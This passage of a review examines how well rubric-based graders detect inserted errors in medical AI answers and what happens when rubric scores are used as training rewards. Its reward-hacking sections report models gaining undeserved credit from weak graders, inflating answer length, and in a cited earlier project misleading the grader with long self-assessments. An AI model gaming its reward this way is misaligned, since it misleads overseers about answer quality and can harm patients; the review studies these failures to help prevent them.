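Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in only 31.1% of pairs, so a paired AUROC of 0.599 does not mean that the rubrics detected 60% of the errors. The altered version scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, probably mostly because some verdicts vary from one grading to the next. If this variation favoured the original equally often, the rubrics detected only about 31.1 − 11.2 = 20% of the errors. The same calculation gives about 9% for LiveMedBench and 3% for HealthBench Professional. Paired AUROC also ignores how far the score fell, so a detected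 error may have lowered the score only slightly.

HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, and Farrow and colleagues think this probably contributed to its many ties. Within HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer ties but no higher AUROC. Among pairs that did not tie, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Extra criteria that don't cover the error don't help detect it, but they add chances for a verdict to change by accident, in either direction.

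### Which errors changed the score

The table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 kinds of error. It omits failure to ask for missing information, which occurred only six times. For the last column, three models looked for criteria about the content that the error changed, excluding the 34 criteria that many conversations share.

| Error | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC | Answers with no criterion about it |
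|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Needless urgency (over-triage) | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 0.593 | 41% |
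| Overgeneralisation | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 0.516 | 95% |

A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain will expect urgency to matter, so most under-triage lowers the score. A criterion can catch a wrong threshold only if it names the right number, such as the blood pressure at which treatment should start, and few criteria do. Every reviewer considered wrong doses and wrong thresholds serious, yet the rubrics detected neither better than chance. Two models could therefore differ greatly in how often they get doses wrong and still have similar HealthBench scores.

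Invented studies and extra diagnoses are hard to detect for a different reason. Most criteria check whether an answer includes something useful, and no rubric writer can list everything that an answer should not add. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) tested rubric benchmarks by making three kinds of simple change to the answers, and its results are also consistent with this. According to Farrow and colleagues' summary, negating sentences strongly affected HealthBench scores, while irrelevant additions affected them far less. Negation can reverse advice that a rubric is likely to include, for example by turning "call an ambulance" into "do not call an ambulance".

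Even criteria about the altered content often failed to detect the error. For single criteria, Farrow and colleagues found a paired AUROC of 0.609 for those about the altered content, 0.541 for the shared criteria and 0.508 for unrelated ones. This is partly because a criterion counted as relevant to a dosing error if it referred to the drug. In the fever example, "Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen for discomfort" would count, although the answer meets it whatever dose it gives.

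### Other graders, other answers and real errors

Farrow and colleagues had three graders score another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, in which DeepSeek V3.2 had inserted the errors:

| Grader | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC | Extra diagnosis only | Wrong threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 | 0.512 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 | 0.780 | 0.539 |
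| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 | 0.634 | 0.537 |

Gemini detected more errors than GPT-4.1, the official grader, especially unsupported diagnoses, so some of the misses are due to the choice of grader. But ties were still the most common outcome for every grader, and none did well on thresholds. The majority outcome of the three graders gave 0.638, lower than Gemini alone. When GPT-4.1 graded the original set again, its result hardly changed (0.594 and 0.598, counting every pair equally).

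The rubrics also caught errors less often in o3's answers than in those of OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model that scores only 0.185 on the same conversations. The original answer scored higher than the altered version in 30.8% of pairs for o3, compared with 46.7% for OpenBioLLM-70B. Errors in longer answers changed the score less often, and o3's answers were more than twice as long, but length explained less than half of the difference. The rubrics may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, although a comparison of a few models cannot establish that.

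The 20% detection rate does not estimate how many real errors HealthBench detects, because real errors may be easier or harder to detect than inserted ones. A model that misunderstands a condition may make several related mistakes, and a rubric is more likely to detect at least one of them than a single changed number. The study also used only a tenth of HealthBench's conversations, to save money. The average also depends on the mix of errors. Fabricated evidence, which reviewers thought could change care in only half of their reviews, made up 23% of the HealthBench pairs. Leaving it out would raise the paired AUROC from 0.594 to about 0.62, so the low result does not depend on the errors that reviewers found least serious.

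### Specific and general criteria

A broad criterion such as "Contains a dangerous factual error" would in principle cover any such error, including a wrong paracetamol dose, but the grader can detect only the errors that its own knowledge allows it to identify. A specific criterion such as "Gives a paracetamol dose above 15 mg per kilogram" gives the grader the relevant fact, but doesn't cover a mistake about ibuprofen.

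Farrow and colleagues tested this trade-off on MedHallu, a set of medical research questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. They graded 490 pairs with three kinds of rubric. One had the same 12 general criteria for every question, such as medical accuracy and relevance. A program called OpenRubrics wrote general principles suited to each question, and another, RubricHub, wrote long lists of specific facts. These are the paired AUROCs:

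| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same general criteria for every question | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With general criteria, the result depended heavily on the grader. GPT-4.1 did almost as well with them as with specific ones, while the small Qwen model did little better than chance. On the hardest false answers, Qwen scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one. Specific criteria brought the three graders' results close together. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hardest answers from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 4% to 39%.

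But specific criteria often didn't address the subject at all. On the hardest questions, 73% of the criteria that checked facts were met by neither answer, compared with 54% of the other criteria. RubricHub also had the unusual advantage of receiving most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A physician writing criteria for HealthBench doesn't know in advance which facts a model's answer will contain.

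### Two ways to detect more errors

One remedy is to add criteria for known kinds of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 descriptions into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the original and altered answers. The other remedy is to look up an answer's claims, which they did with a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, turns each claim into a Google search and decides whether the results support it. They tried this method on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally.

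| Error | Added criterion flagged altered answer | Search flagged altered claim | Search flagged original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 100.0% | 54.3% |
| Needless urgency | 86.4% | 87.0% | 52.8% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 97.2% | 61.1% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 93.8% | 55.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27.1% | 84.8% | 40.0% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

The added criteria worked well for some errors but still missed most wrong doses and thresholds, even though the grader had a description of the exact kind of error. They detected only 2.2% of omissions. Most of the criteria raised few false alarms, flagging less than 2% of the original answers, but the criterion on failure to ask for information flagged about 45%.

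The 90.6% for fabricated evidence is also misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated, sometimes because it treated 2026 as the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The grader was evidently flagging studies it did not recognise, so the criterion could penalise a model for citing good recent research.

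Search was much better at wrong doses. Across all the error types it covered, the program picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of answers and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, which means it detected about 78% of errors that the rubric had missed. But it also flagged text in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified o3's answers, so some of these flags may point to real errors, but many are probably false alarms. (The main text presents the 55.3% as the share of original answers with a flagged claim. The appendix describes it as the result for the passage that the error later changed, which would be much worse, because each answer contains dozens of claims.)

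Some flags are false alarms, so a developer could not simply subtract points for each one. Search is more useful for choosing which claims a clinician should check, and a better set of sources might reduce the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, a method designed for medical answers, but it split each answer into about 170 claims and was too expensive to run.

### Looking for gaps in the rubric itself

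Developers could also examine a rubric before anyone uses it. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ways a rubric can fail, including missing criteria, vague wording and several requirements bundled into one criterion. According to Farrow and colleagues' summary, the study found that rubrics written by models were broad but imprecise, while those written by people were reliable but rigid.

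*Are We Grading Properly?* applied this list to HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 judged that 97.7% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt called for, and a majority vote of five models put the share at 89.1%. These figures agree with the benchmark's poor result in the error test, but they are weaker evidence than that test. The five models often disagreed about which conversations and criteria were faulty, with average kappas from 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault.

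Models may also find fault too easily. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be sound. Some of the undamaged rubrics may have had real faults, but a model's opinion that a criterion is missing still needs checking.

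Criteria that bundle several items can also hide gaps. On HealthBench Professional, a criterion that requires "at least one of the following" gives full credit once an answer meets one item, so errors in the other items do not lower the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* split all bundled criteria into separate parts, including those that require every item. The scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but the ranking stayed the same. The original wording may be right where one item is enough.

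Even when a criterion covers an error, the error may lower the score only slightly. Aich and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to simulate a panel of experts, which decided which criteria were essential in the 60 rubrics, drawn from benchmarks for professional and computer tasks. An answer that failed only the essential criterion with the fewest points kept 95% of its score on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, criteria that were more essential tended to carry fewer points. Human experts might have judged different criteria to be essential.

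### Clinical guidelines or expert opinion

All of this assumes that the criteria are medically correct. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench relies too much on individual physicians' opinions, which can turn regional habits and personal preferences into a standard for everyone. They consider this a particular risk in low- and middle-income countries. They propose basing criteria on versioned clinical guidelines, so that anyone can see which recommendation a criterion reflects and when it changed. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another, and proposes generating the criteria from guidelines automatically.

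The best evidence against this criticism comes from HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 of its criteria with guidelines, using a language model and manual checks:

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
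| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 |
| Not a clinical matter, such as formatting or asking for details | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the 985 clinical criteria and contradict fewer than 3%, so physicians' opinions mostly matched the published evidence. This result may not hold for the original HealthBench, which Mutisya and colleagues criticised, because its physicians followed a different procedure and Hisada and colleagues had to correct faults in some of its rubrics.

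A benchmark based only on guidelines could leave out the kinds of things that the 150 non-clinical criteria cover. A guideline on diabetes may specify when to start insulin but not how to reply to someone who is afraid of needles. Guidelines also differ between countries, so a benchmark that followed one country's could introduce the regional bias that Mutisya and colleagues want to avoid.

A grader could check more doses and thresholds if it received the numbers from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* links each medical criterion to a passage from a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. The record for each criterion can include the patient group, the unit and the threshold, which a grader could compare with the answer. This would help with the paracetamol example only if someone had written a criterion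 about the dose.

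## What happens when models are trained toward the grader

A grader's scores can also be used to train the model being graded, in which case the model learns the grader's mistakes. Farrow and colleagues point out that errors the rubric does not cover also go unpenalised in training as well as in testing.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can calculate the reward by checking the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to extend this method to questions without a single correct answer.

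They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o turned each reference answer into a rubric. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model's four answers to the insulin question score 0.41, 0.50, 0.73 and 1.00. The average is 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.23, so the advantages are −1.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.5. If only the best answer addressed the fear of needles, the model will address it more often.

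Adding 0.1 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so a grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount can still train the model well. Scoring only one of the four too high is more harmful, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised that score. The effect of a grading error that barely changes a benchmark average can therefore grow over hundreds of updates.

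### Gains on HealthBench

The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the grader's marks without a rubric. In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Marks out of ten, no rubric | 23.9 |
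| Marks out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics that models wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. In a further test, leaving out the criteria about mistakes to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter, so these criteria may have been too vague to help.

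Other projects looked for cheaper or better rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of preferred and rejected answers and had it write criteria that explained the preference. Training on verdicts based on these criteria raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8. *RubricHub* (2026) is a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing. Farrow and colleagues report that it has also improved HealthBench scores.

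In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid physicians about $15,000 to revise rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted for 7,034 medical questions. Training with the draft rubrics raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's HealthBench score from 40.6 to 46.9, and training with the revised rubrics instead raised it to 51.0. *Health-SCORE* condensed HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks into 29 general ones and applied only those relevant to each question. On these tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 with this method, compared with 32.1 with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 27.8 with a single general criterion.

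### What a higher score could mean

The simplest explanation for such gains is that the answers improved. But the model may instead have adapted to the grader's tastes, or to the kind of thing that rubrics ask for, such as lists of warning signs. Three tests would help to tell these apart:

| Cause of the gain | Unrelated grader, same rubrics | Experts compare answers blind, without a rubric | Independent fact check |
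|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | gain remains | experts prefer the new answers | no more errors than before |
| Adapting to the grader | gain shrinks | no clear preference | no improvement |
| Adapting to the kind of criterion | gain remains | no clear preference, or experts prefer the old answers | errors may increase |

A second grader is the cheapest of these tests, but it cannot distinguish better answers from answers that merely suit the rubric.

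Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to train and to test their model, so their HealthBench gain is compatible with all three explanations. They also report a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, where a grader's preferences hardly affect the score. But that gain came from a separate model trained on science questions chosen to match the test's subjects, so it supports the method but does not show that the medical model's answers improved.

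*Health-SCORE* tested its models on physicians' rubrics instead of its own 29 criteria, but the two are closely related. Its experts checked 500 of the criteria that went into the 29, a tenth of the total, which means there were about 5,000. The 477 conversations on health data tasks also contain about 5,000 criteria, so the rubrics of the test conversations were probably among the sources. The researchers regraded only GPT-5 with the criteria in its prompt using o3, not the models they had trained.

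Apparently none of these projects had physicians compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward while moving away from the reward's purpose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's rubrics with two graders, a weak one (GPT-4o mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training, regraded the answers.

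Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met. The table shows how many of these all three panel members marked as not met:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical training with GPT-4o mini, the panel considered almost two thirds of the newly earned credit undeserved. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated this run with models two and four times as large.

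The problem also appeared on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model scored 21.4 before training. When trained with the weak grader, it peaked at 29.3 after 200 updates and fell to 27.7 by update 450, although the weak grader's own scores kept rising until near the end. When trained with the strong grader, it reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6.

The undeserved credit came from ordinary grading mistakes. Graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that was not there, or gave credit for being on the right general topic. For example, a grader might mark "Tells him to call an ambulance and explains why" as met when the explanation is missing. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

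### More complete but less accurate answers

A strong grader solved only part of the problem. After the medical training with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without rubrics, both for the questions from the training collection and for HealthBench:

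| | Collection, before | Collection, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2,067 | 3,444 |

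Mahmoud and colleagues think one-sided rubrics are a likely cause. In a sample of RubricHub's rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 23%, and overall quality declined much less there.

This model's official HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. Under OpenAI's length adjustment, the two scores become 20.8 and 22.2, so the gain shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.4. The higher score clearly depended on much longer answers, though this does not prove that the rest of the gain came from padding.

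Answer length and score are not always correlated. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, tested them on 2,500 others, and found correlations of at most 0.08 between length and score. But that figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, some of which need longer answers than others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.51 on RubricHub's rubrics.

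The drop in factual correctness may partly reflect answers making more claims. The panel's instructions based this rating on the number of errors in an answer, with one or two errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1, so an answer with three times as many claims will get a lower rating even if the same share of them is wrong. In the researchers' separate count of claims, answers that met more criteria contained more false claims, but the share that was false was hardly related to the rubric score. More false claims in one answer are still bad for a patient, but they don't necessarily mean the model had become less knowledgeable.

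The panel's instructions also favored a short, accurate answer over a longer one with several mistakes, which may have tilted the overall verdict toward the original model. The panel's members are also models. They agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other, but that test covered single criteria, not overall quality. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may have affected the size of the differences.

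Another result suggests that a rubric score depends heavily on knowing the criteria. On the medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 out of 1. When the researchers put the criteria in its prompt, it scored 0.75, about twice the best score from training with GPT-4o mini. Many of the criteria state the required fact, so the prompt also supplied some medical knowledge. Still, much of the original shortfall came from leaving out points the rubric's author wanted.

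### Gains that carry over to other tests

One argument for rubric rewards is that without some form of grading, reinforcement learning would be confined to tasks with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that they can help even when a program can check the result, for instance by penalising a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. It also describes a project in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

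Rubrics also make smaller graders more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with graders of different sizes, the models scored 0.250 to 0.279 if the graders used rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 if they didn't.

Some gains extend well beyond the training questions. Lyu and colleagues used their 7,034 medical questions plus another 16,872, with rubrics based on 119 principles that physicians had approved. The grader was Qwen3-32B. They then tested two models on HealthBench, on LLMEval-Med (another medical benchmark) and on Arena-Hard v2.0:

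| Test | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 30B model, before | 30B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 52.9 | 46.8 | 59.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 33.4 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 87.2 | 67.0 | 79.8 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 44.7 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 15.0 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 74.6 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.2 | 61.3 | 34.9 | 79.4 |

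The largest gain for the 4B model, 48 points, was in creative writing, although all the training questions were medical. The models had evidently done more than memorise what HealthBench's physicians want, but medical questions can hardly have taught them much about poetry or code. Training usually stopped helping within 20 updates of 64 questions each, or about 1,280 questions.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the Arena-Hard gains to better general habits, such as following the user's intent and organising advice clearly. Longer or more heavily formatted answers could also have contributed. Testing this would require comparing the lengths of the answers and the win rates with and without style control.

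*OpenRubrics* reports such a comparison, and the results point in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Arena-Hard, with style control | 42.8 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.3 |

On Arena-Hard, the model gained far more with style control than without it, which may mean its answers had become better but plainer. On AlpacaEval, most of the gain disappeared after the correction for length, which may mean the answers had become longer. The figures for the original model come from another paper, so differences in grading could account for part of either gain.

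*Health-SCORE* found that its gains carried over to CSEDB, a medical benchmark from China with different tasks and its own expert-written criteria. It also showed that training on rubrics does not have to produce long answers. The average answer fell from 683 tokens before training to 364 after. One of the 29 criteria is that answers should not be long or redundant, which may have helped, but training on the physicians' rubrics also reduced the average, to 425 tokens.

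### Public prompts in training data

Anyone can download both benchmarks' prompts and HealthBench's rubrics, so a model may have trained on them. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. For each training question, GPT-5.1 wrote three answers after seeing the rubric and a physician's ideal answer, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to imitate GPT-5.1's answers.

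The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3 to about 52, while its score on the other 2,000 showed no lasting improvement. A model trained this way would gain about six points on the full benchmark (60% of the 10.7-point gain) without getting better at answering new questions. Leaked prompts without rubrics or good answers would presumably help less.

Training on part of HealthBench does not always end in memorisation. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on HealthBench conversations, but they used reinforcement learning, and the model improved on conversations it had not seen. But the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics for both the training and test conversations, so this kind of test cannot rule out that the model adapted to the kind of criteria they write.

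Arena-Hard has no answer key to memorise, but a developer could deliberately or accidentally train on a stronger model's answers to its prompts. Arena-Hard's first version took its prompts from Chatbot Arena, and RubricHub includes questions from LMSYS-1M, a public collection that also contains conversations from that site. Lyu and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena questions, but only medical ones, which are unlikely to overlap with Arena-Hard's coding, mathematics and creative-writing prompts. A developer could check for leaks by running BenchBuilder on recent conversations to produce new prompts, then comparing scores on the old and new sets.

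### Making rewards harder to exploit

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that answers without any useful content could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks. Models can also discover tricks during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models misled the grader by writing long assessments of their own answers. The researchers on that project responded by adding criteria against such tricks.

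More recent work tries to prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This may keep the model from relying too heavily on any one criterion, but it cannot penalise a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. It also mentions combining several reward models, and new benchmarks that test rubrics with deceptive answers to impossible tasks.

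Developers can also stop training before the answers get worse, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rose as the model improved. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, it stopped rising midway through training, at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. In the three medical runs with that grader, stopping when the probability stopped rising gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with up to 1.81 for stopping where the training grader's score was highest.

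This signal helps with a weak grader but not with a one-sided rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the signal kept improving until the end of training, but the panel favoured the original model when it judged without rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about errors, adding new ones and updating rubrics during training, but they did not test these changes.

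## Whether a high score means better writing or better health advice

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that met more of the rubrics' criteria, but when their panel judged answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's. Deciding which result reflects quality requires a standard from outside the benchmark. For writing, that could be what readers prefer, and for health advice, whether the people who receive it make better decisions.

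### What a score takes for granted

Chehbouni and colleagues divide measurement into four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, a scoring procedure, and the scores. In HealthBench, the concept is good health advice and the definition is the best possible reply to the user's last message. The procedure is the rubric and its grader, and the score might be 0.60. Part of the concept can be lost at each step. For example, good advice in a clinic often starts with several questions, but HealthBench's definition allows only one reply.

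The paper examines four assumptions behind the use of graders: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they work at scale, and that they save money.

A grader can replace people only if the human judgments it is compared with are sound. SummEval, a popular test of graders, consists of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. Of three studies that tested graders on it, one used the original definition of fluency, one used a new one and one gave none. Their scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. A high correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings in such a study does not show that the grader and the people were judging the same quality.

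A capable evaluator applies the criteria it is given, not its own version of them. A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a grader has done so, because the studies of grader explanations that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed never checked whether the explanation was the real reason for the verdict. Grading at scale creates another problem, because developers often use the same graders to train models and then to test them. Low cost doesn't make a score valid either. The quality of data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, declined after researchers had praised it as a cheap source of human ratings.

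The paper also lists seven kinds of validity, which raise these questions about the two benchmarks:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | GPT-4o outscores GPT-3.5 Turbo on HealthBench |
| Content | Does the test cover everything that matters? | Few rubrics check doses |
| Convergent | Do the scores match other measures of the same quality? | Arena-Hard ranks models much as Chatbot Arena does |
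| Discriminant | Do the scores also follow something else? | Longer answers earn more points on HealthBench |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict results outside the test? | Patients might choose the right care more often |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know? | Physicians should outscore an old chatbot |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers train models toward rubrics |

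Most of the evidence for both benchmarks concerns convergent validity. Predictive validity is harder to test, because researchers have to find out what people do after reading an answer.

### Stories that readers voted for

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares graders with readers of r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for each other's prompts. Each of the 2,480 test pairs has two stories for the same prompt, one with clearly more upvotes. For a prompt that asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, the winning story is about a singer who bows to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone and pours out shampoo.

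The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the newer story, so that it could not win merely by being online longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

| Grader | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Best models trained on 43,827 other pairs | 78% |
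| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

GPT-4.1, which many developers use to grade Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, picked the readers' favourite about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer graders may do better, but pairs with closer vote totals would be harder to judge. Training a grader to write out its reasons before giving a verdict lowered its agreement with readers to 72%, although writing out reasons had helped GPT-4.1 judge single criteria in Pan and colleagues' test.

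The trained grader was much less successful with new stories by AI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the grader picked the best and worst for each prompt. 46 people compared the two and preferred the story the grader had rated best only 56.4% of the time. The stories may have been similar in quality, which would make any preference weak. But a developer who uses a grader to improve a model faces the same kind of choice.

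The grader also performed close to chance on four of five other collections of writing, with agreement between 47% and 54%. Those collections contain mostly AI-written text or edited drafts, and some use experts' preferences instead of readers' votes. The grader did better on the fifth, a set of style imitations, with 67% agreement. Training it on what one group of readers likes in one kind of story therefore did not make it a general judge of writing.

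### Marketing ideas

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, collected 11,012 blind comparisons from 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy. Sixteen models wrote short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands. Three graders then judged the same pairs in both orders, using three sets of instructions. The table shows the rank correlations with the human rankings under instructions adapted from EQ-Bench, a benchmark for creative writing:

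| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Ideas | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Wild ideas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 across the three sets of instructions. The graders often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it in the middle.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that graders should not replace experts or rank models for this work. But the human ranking was itself uncertain. The professionals would choose the best model over the worst only about 61% of the time. Each model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons per type of task, so its Bradley–Terry score would typically have a random error of about 0.09, while the best and worst models were usually less than 0.3 apart. Even a perfect grader would not have matched that ranking closely. The low correlations are good evidence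 against using these graders to choose between similar models, but weaker evidence that the graders can't identify bad ideas.

### EQ-Bench and professional writers

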